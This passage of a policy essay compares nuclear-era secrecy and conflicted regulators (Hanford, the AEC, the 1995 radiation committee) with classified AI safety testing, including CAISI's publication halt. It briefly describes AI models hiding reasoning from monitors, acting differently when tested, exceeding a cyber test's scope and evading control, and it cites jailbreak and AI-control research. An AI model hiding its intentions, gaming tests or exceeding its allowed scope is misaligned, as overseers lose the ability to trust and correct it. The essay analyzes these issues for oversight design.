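Hanford's safety staff took part in the decision. Jack Healy, a radiation safety specialist, recalled giving the final approval himself and did not remember any pressure from the Air Force. Herbert Parker, Hanford's manager, afterwards called the risk negligible but wrote that the safety staff would resist another such release. The public learned of the release only in 1986. Goodman found no record that anyone had weighed the benefits against the risks, and found no lasting benefit to American intelligence.

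Nobody in 1949 knew that people, especially children, take in most of this iodine by drinking milk from cows that graze on contaminated grass. The experimenters were lucky that the cows near Hanford were not grazing in December. The committee concluded that the release had quite limited effects on public health, but the National Park Service blames it for long-term illnesses among many local people. It's hard to separate the effects of this release from those of Hanford's other releases, which were far larger in total.

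A public warning would have let people stay indoors, but it could not have included advice to avoid the milk, because that danger had not yet been discovered. Secrecy may have delayed the discovery, since a biologist who had to lie to a farmer to examine a cow could not easily ask farmers or independent veterinarians for help. But nobody has shown that an open program would have discovered the danger before 1949.

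### The 1995 committee's findings

President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments in January 1994, after newspapers reported on the plutonium injections. Its 14 members had access to secret records. Their *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* counts nearly 4,000 government-sponsored radiation experiments between 1944 and 1974, along with several hundred deliberate releases of radiation into the environment. Most of the experiments used small doses and probably did no physical harm, and researchers generally worked hard to limit the risk. These judgments are uncertain, however, because the committee found only fragmentary evidence for most of the experiments.

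The committee thought the greatest harm from the experiments and releases might be the distrust they left behind. Many witnesses felt the government had kept secrets from Americans rather than from the enemy.

This conclusion does not fit the uranium miners, whose case the committee also examined. At least several hundred died of lung cancer after breathing radon, a radioactive gas, at levels well above those known to be hazardous. Government researchers studied the miners while they worked, but the government neither required ventilation in the mines nor adequately warned the men. The worst loss of life in the committee's findings therefore came from a danger that experts already knew about and could have reduced.

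### Known and unknown dangers

These cases are a useful guide to secrecy only if they distinguish dangers that scientists understood from dangers that nobody did.

| Danger | What scientists knew | Who lacked the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium in water at Oak Ridge | Los Alamos understood the physics but lacked exact limits | The plant's managers and workers |
| Plutonium cores assembled by hand | The experimenters understood the danger | Perhaps only the security guards |
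| Plutonium in the body | It was probably harmful, but nobody knew the safe dose | Everyone |
| Radioactive iodine in milk | Nobody knew about it in 1949 | Everyone |
| Radon in uranium mines | It was a known hazard, and ventilation reduced it | Many of the miners |

Oak Ridge is the only clear case in which compartmentalization itself created a serious danger, and one visit exposed it. The miners suffered because officials failed to act on what they knew, which can happen without classification. More people working openly might have found the answers about plutonium and iodine sooner, but these cases can't prove it.

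### How AI differs

Some dangers in AI development resemble the one at Oak Ridge. One team on a classified project might learn that a certain kind of training teaches models to hide their reasoning. If compartmentalization prevents the team training the next model from learning this, that team could repeat a mistake that a ten-minute conversation would have prevented. A project could avoid much of this danger by letting safety staff visit every team and explain the reasons for their rules, as Feynman did.

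That would not solve the central problem of AI safety. Los Alamos could send Feynman because its physicists already understood the danger, but a team that wants to prove its model is aligned has no such experts to call on. In this respect AI is more like plutonium in 1944 or iodine in 1949, except that it has no equivalent of the radium cases, from which doctors at least knew what kind of injury to expect.

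Danger is also harder to measure in an AI model than in a plutonium core. Slotin's colleagues had instruments that counted neutrons, and measuring the core did not change how it behaved. A model may behave differently because it is being tested, so a classified AI project could give all its staff the latest test results and still leave them with a false idea of how dangerous the model was.

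## What happens to AI safety research when results are classified

Researchers at competing AI labs learn about one another's safety findings mainly from published work, so classifying results could recreate Oak Ridge's problem across the industry. The closest real-world test began in June 2026, when the White House reportedly told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, to stop publishing its assessments of AI models.

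### The publication halt at CAISI

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes a June 9 Wall Street Journal report, which cited unnamed sources. Officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies.

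Nobody has published the instruction itself, but later evidence supports the report. In a letter released on June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In November, the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026) reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

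Most of CAISI's tests had never been public. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). In late 2024, under its old name, the office and its British counterpart published joint tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. Its best-known assessments since then cover Chinese models, including two reports on DeepSeek and one on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking.

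CAISI also published work on methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought comments on a draft guide to running reproducible tests, and the *CAISI Research Blog* discussed how models cheat on tests of AI agents. The work on cheating was probably more useful for safety than another ranking of models, because any lab that runs such tests can have the same problem.

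Some results are still being published. In July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute released an assessment of Kimi K3, Moonshot's latest model at the time. In October, Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks called DualChem, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). (CAISI is now officially CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) On November 24, NIST opened another draft guide for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" usually means how much a model improves a person's ability to do something, such as make a weapon.

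None of these is a report on a named American model. The Associated Press therefore described the pause too broadly, but it still seems to apply to the assessments that matter most to American labs. The original reason for the pause was to carry out the order, and the administration finished its testing framework in August, but nobody has announced that the pause is over.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives an idea of what officials will still release. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the leading American models, which the assessment does not name, averaged 28.5. Four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for letting anyone download the model, the assessment disclosed that Kimi K3's safeguards failed to stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

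A criminal could use that information to choose a free hacking tool. Officials presumably decided that defenders needed the warning more, and the report also publicized an American lead. The same reasoning would seem to favor publishing some results about American models, since most attackers can reach those models only through their developers' safeguards. One possible reason not to is that American companies give CAISI their unreleased models voluntarily and might stop if CAISI embarrassed them.

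CAISI is poorly placed to resist pressure. No law sets out its responsibilities, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, so it has no statutory duty to publish. It has no permanent leader, and its $10 million budget is about an eighth of the British institute's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute its findings, while others hope CAISI will gain money and influence. If its assessments aren't published, outsiders will struggle to tell which group was right.

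### The case for and against a secret framework

The June order requires a classified benchmark of hacking skills and lets officials set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The government has explained this secrecy only in general terms. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) quotes the order's phrase "national security considerations", and a summary of the order lists protecting American technology from foreign adversaries as one of the order's aims.

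Secrecy does keep the hacking tasks away from attackers, and from developers who might train a model to score low on them. If the tasks were published, foreign governments might also infer from the NSA's choices what the agency finds difficult.

Errors in a classified test can go unnoticed. A model may fail because its tools were broken, or pass because it found the answer online. Outside specialists often catch such mistakes, but they can't examine classified results. The Brennan Center doubts that agencies weakened by staff cuts can oversee AI risks, and secrecy makes it difficult for the agencies to prove that they can.

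Public tests can still be informative. The Kimi K3 assessment used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading American models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. One weakness of public tasks is that models may have seen the answers during training.

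The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent, has long avoided this problem when testing face recognition. Companies submit their software, and the institute runs it on photographs the companies have never seen and publishes each company's error rates. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a July program that also uses exclusive data to grade AI models. The NSA could similarly keep its tasks secret and still publish scores, or at least an account of how it checks for errors.

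Secrecy is harder to justify for the voluntary framework, because the framework concerns how companies and officials deal with each other. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the administration disclosed neither the test metrics nor the starting date. Tucker (2026) pointed out in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the process could still influence how companies develop and use advanced AI.

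The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for documents on the AI testing framework. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports the group's claim that secrecy could hide corruption, though this is not evidence that officials have hidden any. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

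### A government institute that publishes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is also a government body with early access to labs' models, but it publishes a good deal. In July 2026, AISI named two Chinese models when it released their cyber results. It has published findings about American models too.

In August, for example, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope of a cybersecurity test. Anthropic published its own assessment, so outsiders could read both accounts. CAISI seems to have published no similar report about a named American model since June.

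Classification could also keep more general findings secret. Suppose a government project discovered that new models had become better at hiding their intentions from monitors that read their written reasoning. Every lab that relied on such monitors would need to know, as would anyone who read the labs' assurances.

An American official could probably classify the finding that models hide their reasoning better than they used to, but it is less clear that publishing it would help any attacker. Someone who wants to break into a bank would learn little from it.

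The British institute's record is good evidence that a state body with privileged access can publish useful safety work, but much weaker evidence of what a state would publish if it built the models itself. The institute tests models that other people built, so a bad result does not embarrass its own engineers or delay its own project. It also depends on the labs' goodwill and has sometimes withheld details. In 2024, for example, it published results for several companies' models under color names such as Red and Green.

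### Taking a safety paper apart

If researchers on a government project write a paper on whether a new model can get past a monitor, the parts of that paper will carry very different risks. People arguing over secrecy often treat a paper as a single thing to release or withhold.

| Part of the paper | What publication adds to safety | What it gives an attacker or rival | What the project could release separately |
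|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Other labs can repeat the test and find mistakes in it | Very little for an attacker; some saved effort for a rival | Nearly all of it |
| Test items | Others can check that the tasks measure what the paper claims | Answers to train on, and sometimes a real weakness to exploit | A few sample tasks |
| Results | Labs learn how far they can trust a monitor | A guide to which model is easiest to misuse and how far ahead the leader is | Averages or ranges at first, exact scores later |
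| Model details | Researchers can judge whether a certain kind of training caused the problem | Training methods that could speed up a competitor | The suspected cause, without the full recipe |
| Failure examples | Engineers see exactly how the monitor failed | A trick to copy | Edited examples, or complete ones after a repair |

The method is the easiest part to release, and it may be the most valuable, because a lab that can run the test itself doesn't have to trust anyone else's result. A project could also publish its main finding in one sentence, such as "this kind of monitor missed a third of escapes", without revealing much about the model.

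Examples of failures are the hardest results to handle. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) described an automatic way to find strings of text that made chatbots ignore their safeguards. The researchers found the strings using models that anyone could download, and some also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. They warned the companies before publishing their code. Publication gave mischievous users a tool, but it also gave every developer a standard attack to test against.

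Transcripts of a model deceiving its monitors are less useful to human attackers, but if published, they can end up in the training data of later models, which might learn from them how monitors work. A project could reduce this risk by showing the transcripts only to researchers who agree not to post them.

In the United States, Executive Order 13526 already tells officials to put secret material in a classified addendum, whenever practicable, if it makes up only a small part of a document. But the order also lets them classify a collection of harmless facts if together they reveal something damaging. A nervous official could use that rule to withhold nearly any paper about a frontier model. How much research was published would depend largely on whether researchers had to justify releasing each part of a paper or officials had to justify withholding it.

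Results can also become less sensitive over time. An unreleased model's exact score may be sensitive in March but useless to a rival by September, when a better model has replaced it.

### Which public duties fall away

If a lab's work became secret, several transparency laws would require less of it, though none of them would forbid it to publish.

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems that people sell or use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether the operator is a company or a government. A model that runs both a public chatbot and a military planning tool therefore stays under the act for its public use. The exclusion applies to AI "systems", while the duties to evaluate the most capable AI and report serious incidents apply to developers of general-purpose "models". Lawyers could dispute whether the exclusion covers a model built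 only for a defense agency. In practice, the act would have little effect on an American project that offered nothing in Europe.

California's SB 53 lets developers redact their published safety documents to protect national security or to obey other laws, though it has no general exemption for national security work. Developers must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the complete version for five years. A lab doing secret work could publish a report without its most worrying finding and still comply. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar and also allows redactions.

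Freedom-of-information law applies to federal agencies and not to private companies, so a takeover would in theory give the public a new right to ask for a lab's records. But the law's first exemption covers anything the government has properly classified, which removes most of that right. Agencies must still release any portions they can reasonably separate, which would favor publishing a paper's method even if its results stayed secret. A judge can read the disputed documents in private, but American courts usually defer to agencies on national security. Another exemption protects companies' confidential business information, so an agency could refuse to release what a private lab had told it even if none of it was classified.

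### How much safety progress comes from outside the leading labs

Classifying a lab's safety research would matter less if outsiders contributed little to the field. There seems to be no reliable measure of their share, partly because many papers have both lab and outside authors. The best evidence of their contribution is a handful of influential results.

The attack by Zou and colleagues came mainly from Carnegie Mellon and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Redwood Research, another nonprofit, developed much of the field now called AI control. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt and colleagues assumed that a capable model might be trying to sabotage its users, and tested ways of getting useful work from it safely, such as having a weaker but trusted model check its code.

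A third result is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley and colleagues, most of whom worked outside the major labs. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would wish for. In follow-up work, OpenAI found patterns inside a model that controlled the behavior and showed that a little further training could largely reverse it. Outsiders discovered the problem and a lab with better access explained part of it, and each could build on the other's work because both published.

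The labs have also produced many important results. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method of training models on human preferences that made modern chatbots possible, and much of the leading interpretability research comes from Anthropic. These examples can't establish how much credit outsiders deserve, because people remember successes and forget the many papers that led nowhere.

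All three outside results depended on access to models as well as to papers. The attack started from downloadable models, and the other two studies used OpenAI's models through its paid service. A government project that published every safety paper but let nobody outside use its models would still lose this kind of help. If it instead sold access to its models but classified its papers, outsiders could rediscover some of the dangers but would waste time on problems the project had already solved.

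### What would settle the dispute

Supporters of secrecy would have a much stronger case if they could point to attackers or foreign labs that used a published safety finding to do something they otherwise couldn't have. Intelligence agencies are the most likely to know of such cases. They could publish a yearly count, broken down by which part of the paper enabled the harm, without describing any single case. If nearly all the harm came from failure examples, there would be little reason to classify methods.

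Supporters of openness need evidence that other labs act on published findings, and the British institute's reports could provide it. If several labs change how they test or monitor their models during 2027 and credit one of those reports in their system cards, publication will have had an effect that a classified memo to one developer could not. If no lab changes anything, classifying such a report would seem a smaller loss.

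Newer models have overtaken many of those CAISI had tested by May 2026, so the government could release the older reports with the dangerous tasks removed. The most direct test of the halt's effect would be to ask safety staff at each lab which findings in those reports were new to them and which would have changed a decision. If they name almost none, the halt has done little harm so far. A long list would mean that labs had been repeating mistakes the government already knew about.

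## The Atomic Energy Commission as promoter and judge of its own safety

A government agency can keep a safety finding from the public without classifying it. The Atomic Energy Commission did this several times between 1956 and 1973, mostly with findings that threatened the industry it was trying to build.

### Two duties in one agency

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the commission in charge of making nuclear material and bombs. On August 30, 1954, President Eisenhower signed a second act that made a private nuclear power industry possible (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1985, *The United States' Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*). The commission now had to both encourage nuclear power and regulate its safety. NRC's *History* describes the aim as protecting the public without requirements so heavy that they would hold back the industry.

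*Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) is the fullest account of how the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. J. Samuel Walker was a historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over regulation. The agency gave him its records and left the conclusions to him. According to Walker, the AEC spent most of its attention and money on weapons and on promoting nuclear power, and regulation came third. The same five commissioners made the decisions on all three. Congress did little to counter these priorities, because its powerful Joint Committee on Atomic Energy also wanted reactors built quickly.

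In late 1956 the commission's general counsel, William Mitchell, and its head of licensing, Harold Price, argued for keeping promotion and regulation in one agency. They thought good engineers would not join an agency that only regulated, and that regulators would lose touch with the technology if they no longer worked alongside the people developing it. A study for the Joint Committee found these arguments fairly persuasive while the industry was young.

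### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder, which turns ordinary uranium into plutonium fuel as it runs. What is Nuclear's *Fermi 1 breeder reactor booklet from 1960* (2024) gives the estimated cost as $42 million, all of it private, plus $4.45 million from the commission. The commission also had a political stake in the project. Democrats in Congress wanted the government to build power reactors itself, and the Fermi project was supposed to show that private companies could build them.

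The commission's outside safety advisers were less confident. In November 1955 a much smaller breeder in Idaho had partly melted during an experiment, and nobody had fully explained why its power could rise as it got hotter. On June 6, 1956, the advisers wrote that too little was known to be sure the Fermi reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. They wanted a larger program of experiments. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard physicist who led their review of the design, added that new technologies always produce surprises, often in trivial details, and that a prototype would help find them.

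Price gave the letter to the company, but the commission did not publish it or send it to the Joint Committee. On June 28 the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that he would attend the groundbreaking on August 8, although the commission had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the letter's conclusions aloud to the same subcommittee. When the Joint Committee asked for the whole letter, the commission sent it with a request to keep it "administratively confidential", and the committee returned it.

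The commissioners approved the permit on August 1 by a vote of three to one, with Murray opposed. Senator Clinton Anderson, the Joint Committee's chairman, compared the process to a star chamber, an old English court notorious for its secrecy. The anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear (2016) quotes a speech in which Senator Pat McNamara of Michigan accused the commission of something close to collusion with the company. In October the commission released the letter and admitted that asking for confidentiality had been a mistake.

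The commission could reasonably defend its permit because it allowed the company only to build the reactor. The company had to answer the advisers' questions before it could get permission to run it. The Supreme Court accepted this two-step approach in 1961. But an agency that has let a company spend $42 million will find it harder to refuse permission to run a reactor than permission to build one.

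### The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards

The advisers belonged to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a part-time body that the commission had created and could abolish. In 1957 the commission badly wanted Congress to pass the Price-Anderson Act, which would insure the industry against a catastrophic accident, and Anderson attached his reforms to the bill. They established the committee in law, required it to review every application for a power reactor, and made its reports public. They also required the commission to hold a public hearing on each application.

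Commission officials disliked the reforms because they expected delays and feared that advisers would be less candid if the public could read their reports. They accepted them to get the insurance. The House rejected an amendment by Representative Chet Holifield that would have stopped the commission from licensing a reactor over the committee's objections, so those objections could embarrass the commission without blocking a license.

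By that November the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was reporting under the new law. One of its first reports, *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (1957), covered a test reactor near Sandusky, Ohio. The committee also kept returning to the Fermi reactor. In *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962), it considered whether to let the reactor start at a very low power of one megawatt of heat.

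On October 5, 1966, a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt. The plate had been added late to make the reactor safer in a meltdown, so the accident was close to the kind of surprise Brooks had predicted. Three years later, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was still reviewing plans for a restart, according to its *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969). The reactor ran again in 1970 and closed for good in 1972.

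### The accident study the commission never published

To help Congress decide on the insurance, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated in 1957 how bad a reactor accident could be. The commission published the report, WASH-740, which considered a medium-sized reactor 30 miles from a large city. If half of the radioactive products escaped, the accident could kill up to 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of damage. In the report, the few experts willing to guess put the chance of a major release between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor each year.

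The insurance law was due to expire in 1967, and in 1964 the commission asked Brookhaven to update its 1957 study. Officials hoped that better safety systems would lower the damage estimates. But companies now wanted to build much larger reactors, and the study still had to assume that every safety system failed. According to Walker, Brookhaven's scientists told a meeting that December that the worst case could be 40 to 100 times as bad as the 1957 estimate, and could contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania. They later put the damage at $17 billion.

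A consulting firm examined 1,500 reactor-years of operation and could say with 95 percent confidence only that the chance of a catastrophe was below one in 500 per reactor each year. The firm thought the true figure was much lower, but the operating record was too short to prove it.

Clifford Beck, who led the work for the commission, showed the drafts to a committee of the industry's trade association, which wanted the results withheld. One commissioner, John Palfrey, argued for publishing them, pointing out that the commission was in effect calling the risk "small enough to impose on large populations" but too large for manufacturers to insure themselves. No one seems to have had a good answer to this, but Palfrey eventually went along with his colleagues.

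On June 18, 1965, the commission sent Congress a two-page letter saying the damage could be "substantially more" than in 1957, without giving a number. A commissioner persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to mention the study. When the activist David Pesonen asked for a copy, Palfrey replied that no new report existed, which was true only because the commission had stopped the work before anyone wrote a final version. Pesonen accused the commission of suppression in *The Nation* that October. The commission did not release the drafts, which included an estimate of up to 45,000 deaths, until 1973, under threat of a lawsuit.

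Walker concludes that suppressing the update was understandable and probably inevitable, but that the commission's commitment to nuclear development "compromised the integrity of its regulatory program". He also thinks engineers lost little, because the update contained no important new knowledge about safety. But members of Congress and people in towns near proposed reactors had to decide how much risk to accept without knowing the commission's own estimate of the worst case.

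### Gofman and Tamplin's cancer estimates

John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin worked at Livermore, a weapons laboratory that the University of California ran for the commission. In 1969 Tamplin set out to rebut Ernest Sternglass, a physicist who blamed fallout from bomb tests for an enormous number of infant deaths. Tamplin found that Sternglass had exaggerated the number at least a hundredfold, but he still thought fallout might have caused as many as 4,000 infant deaths and 8,000 fetal deaths.

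The commission liked Tamplin's rebuttal but disliked that it still included an estimate of deaths. John Totter, the commission's director of biology and medicine, urged him to publish that estimate separately in a specialist journal. Tamplin refused, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published the estimate that December.

By then he and Gofman had turned to nuclear power. They calculated that if every American received the permitted average dose of 0.17 rads a year, there would be 17,000 extra cases of cancer annually, and they asked the government to cut the limit at least tenfold. In 1970 they raised their estimate to 32,000 deaths. The commission's staff replied that the whole population could never receive anything like the permitted dose, and that small doses spread over years probably did less harm than the large, sudden doses the two men had extrapolated from.

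The commissioners considered restricting what Gofman and Tamplin said in public but decided to leave criticism to other scientists. Roger Batzel, an associate director at Livermore, still pressed Tamplin to change a paper that called for a halt to building new plants. Walker calls the pressure indefensible, though he notes that the paper Tamplin finally gave was still forceful. He also criticizes the two scientists for misdescribing the existing rules and becoming abusive toward people who disagreed with them. Tamplin lost most of his research staff in 1970 and Gofman left the laboratory in 1973, which both men considered retaliation.

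Gofman and Tamplin's estimates have held up better than their critics expected. In 2006 the US National Academies estimated that a dose of 0.1 sieverts would cause cancer in about one person in 100, and that roughly half of those cancers would be fatal. By that estimate, exposing the roughly 200 million Americans of 1970 to the old limit of 0.0017 sieverts a year would cause about 34,000 cancers and 17,000 deaths for each year of exposure. This is twice the cases in Gofman and Tamplin's first estimate and about half the deaths in their second. Scientists still dispute whether the cancer risk from such small doses is proportional to the dose.

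Gofman and Tamplin's estimate was badly wrong as a forecast, though, because nuclear plants have given the average American only a tiny fraction of the permitted dose. The commission was right that doses would be far below the limit, but this meant that a lower limit would have cost the industry little. The commission's regulatory staff had privately proposed an even larger cut than Gofman and Tamplin wanted, and the Joint Committee blocked it in early 1970. In 1971 the commission proposed limits for ordinary power plants about a hundred times stricter than the old ones.

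### The emergency cooling tests

A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, because radioactive decay at first produces up to 7 percent as much heat as normal operation. If a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, an emergency system has to refill the reactor before the fuel melts. By the late 1960s utilities were ordering reactors so large that a melted core might break through the building around it, and the public's safety depended heavily on the emergency cooling system.

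The regulators needed experiments to find out whether it would work, but another part of the commission controlled the research. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development, was under orders to build a better breeder reactor. With the White House holding down budgets, he moved money to the breeder from the reactors that companies were buying. Walker reports that annual spending on safety research for those reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971.

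In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model reactor with an electrically heated core nine inches long. About 90 percent of the emergency water escaped through the same break as the original coolant, and almost none reached the core. A real core is 12 feet long and has several coolant loops where the model had one, so the tests did not prove that a real system would fail. But the engineers' methods had not predicted the result, and the commission was using similar methods to license plants.

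Price told the advisory committee in March 1971 that his staff was no longer sure it could vouch for several plants awaiting permits. He set up a task force and wanted no public discussion until it reported. Its chairman, Stephen Hanauer, found that eight of the 12 researchers on the Idaho work were about to lose their jobs for lack of money, and that the laboratory had already taken the test model apart.

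### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

In June 1971, the commission issued interim rules that required companies to show by calculation that the metal around the fuel would stay below 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit. Opponents challenged the rules at one licensing hearing after another, so the commission held a single national hearing, which opened on January 27, 1972, and ran on and off until July 1973. Daniel Ford, a young economist, and Henry Kendall, a physicist, prepared much of the opponents' technical case for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

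Cross-examination revealed information that the commission's reports had omitted. Two of its staff members, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had advised against the interim rules before it adopted them. Philip Rittenhouse, an engineer at Oak Ridge, testified about his doubts and named more than two dozen colleagues who shared them. Managers from Idaho said that Shaw's division had limited what they could report.

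In *The Cult of the Atom* (1982), Ford uses the commission's internal files to argue that its leaders knew about serious safety problems and chose to protect the industry. Walker, working from many of the same records, describes officials who sincerely thought a disaster very unlikely and kept choosing short-term solutions. The two disagree more about motives than about events. Walker's version may be more worrying for someone designing an agency, because if he is right, more honest officials would not have fixed the problem.

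In December 1973 the commission lowered the temperature limit to 2,200 degrees and required more cautious calculations. The large-scale tests that Shaw's division had delayed began in 1978, and the fuel stayed cooler than the calculations had predicted. The laboratory engineers were right that the commission did not know how well emergency cooling worked, although it worked better than they had feared. In 1979 about half the core melted at Three Mile Island, after operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling.

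### Alvin Weinberg's removal

Alvin Weinberg had directed Oak Ridge since 1955 and had helped invent the type of reactor in dispute. In early 1972 he wrote to the commission's new chairman, James Schlesinger, that he distrusted elaborate calculations that nobody had checked with full-scale experiments. In his memoirs he recalls Holifield telling him that if he was worried about the safety of reactors, it might be time for him to leave nuclear energy. By the end of 1973 he was no longer director.

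Weinberg and the commission disagreed about reactor design as well as safety. He wanted the commission to develop a reactor fueled by molten salt, a rival to Shaw's breeder, but it was closing that program down. It is hard to say over which disagreement he was removed. Either way, his removal would probably have worried an Oak Ridge engineer who had just testified against the interim rules.

### Why Congress split the commission

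President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. In January 1975, it replaced the Atomic Energy Commission with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the new Energy Department in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The NRC (2014) credits the split with making oversight of the industry credible, though it is describing its own origins.

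The four disputes had made the old arrangement hard to defend, even for supporters of nuclear power, who needed the public to trust reactor licenses. The Arab oil embargo of October 1973 also strongly influenced the timing of the change. After it, the government wanted one agency to develop every source of energy, including coal and solar power. Licensing reactors did not fit that job, so the licensing staff had to move elsewhere anyway. The act also gave the NRC its own research office, which answered part of Mitchell and Price's old objection, because regulators no longer had to rely on someone like Shaw for their experiments.

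The split covered only civilian nuclear power. The agency that made nuclear weapons went on judging the safety of its own plants. Congress did not create an outside safety board for those plants until 1988, after years of revelations about contamination and aging reactors.

### Secrecy or conflicting duties

Secrecy may have been the lesser of the two causes, because the commission might have made much the same decisions if it had published everything but kept both its duties. That nearly happened at Fermi, where members of Congress heard the advisers' conclusions a month before the vote and the commission approved the reactor anyway. Gofman and Tamplin published freely, but the limit did not change until 1971. Publishing the Idaho results at once would have started the argument over emergency cooling some months earlier, but it would not have restored the research money that Shaw had moved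 to the breeder.

If the commission had kept its secrets but had no industry to promote, it would have had little reason to hide the accident study, and its regulators could have ordered their own cooling experiments in the 1960s. The conflict of duties therefore seems to have done more of the direct harm than secrecy did, and it also caused most of the secrecy. None of the disputed findings was secret for national security reasons.

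None of the four disputes is known to have led to a radiation death, but the uranium miners' deaths from lung cancer fit the same pattern. For years the commission was the only legal buyer of the uranium they mined, and it maintained that mine safety was someone else's responsibility.

But secrecy prolonged the conflict, because each dispute led to change only after it became public. The reforms of 1957 helped by guaranteeing hearings, which the commission had accepted to get an insurance bill passed. Fifteen years later, opponents kept asking about emergency cooling at these hearings, which exposed the doubts of the commission's own engineers.

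### If one agency used and tested frontier AI

The NSA already tests and uses frontier models, but it has less of a conflict of interest than the Atomic Energy Commission did, because it has no duty to promote the AI industry. Its position is closer to that of the weapons plants that Congress left out of the 1974 split. A state project that built its own models would recreate the commission's full conflict of interest. Its safety testers could depend on the development staff for computing power, much as Price's regulators depended on Shaw for experiments.

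Secrecy would probably be worse at an AI agency than it was at the commission. The agency could classify an inconvenient result, while the commission mostly had to rely on evasive letters and favors from editors. Someone in Murray's position could still take a classified result to members of Congress entitled to see it, but someone in Pesonen's would have no document to sue for, and someone in Tamplin's could go to prison for presenting his paper. Rittenhouse was able to name his colleagues because the tests were unclassified and the commission had to answer its opponents at a public hearing. Executive Order 14409 requires no such hearing for its classified tests.

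## Review of classified AI work by cleared outsiders

A classified AI project couldn't discuss its test results at a public hearing, but it could show them to a few outsiders with clearances. A cleared external review body is a group outside the project's chain of command whose members may see and judge its classified work. The internal board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes could stop a training run, but it would be part of the project. An external body could tell Congress if that board made a mistake.

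Anyone designing such a body has to decide who appoints and removes its members, who grants their clearances, what they may inspect, whether they have their own technical staff, whether they can block a decision or only advise, and what they may publish. The American government has made these choices differently for nuclear weapons, surveillance and military research.

| Body | Who appoints and removes | What it may inspect | Technical staff | Power | Publication |
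|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drell panel (1990) | A House committee | Nuclear weapons safety | Little; it used the weapons laboratories' calculations | Advises | An unclassified report |
| JASON | Members choose new members; sponsors can end the contract | Whatever the sponsor provides | The members themselves | Advises | The sponsor decides |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | The president, with Senate confirmation | Nuclear weapons plants and laboratories | Around 100 staff, many of them engineers | Advises; the Energy Department must reply | Recommendations and most reports |
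| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | The president, with Senate confirmation | Counterterrorism programs | A small staff, mostly lawyers | Advises | Reports, after agencies remove secrets |
| Congressional committees | Voters and party leaders | In principle, nearly everything | Few specialists | Can cut off money and change the law | Can vote to publish, but usually negotiate |
| Inspectors general | Usually the president, with Senate confirmation | Their own agency | Auditors and investigators | Advise | Many reports, without the secrets |

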